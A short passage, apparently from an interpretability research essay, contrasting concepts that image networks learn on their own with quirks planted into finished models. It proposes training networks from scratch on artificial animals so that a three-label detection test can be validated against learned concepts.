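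A concept like "head" also differs from a planted quirk in how it forms. The animal network would have built it up gradually from eyes, ears and outlines because it helped with the task, while most planted quirks are added to a finished model. A closer match would be to train two sets of image networks from scratch on the same pictures of artificial animals. The correct answer would depend on the head for one set of networks and on the fur for the other. Researchers could use interventions to confirm which networks had come to rely on heads, then run the three-label test on all of them. The pass rates would still apply only to artificial animals, but would come from concepts the networks had learned on their own.
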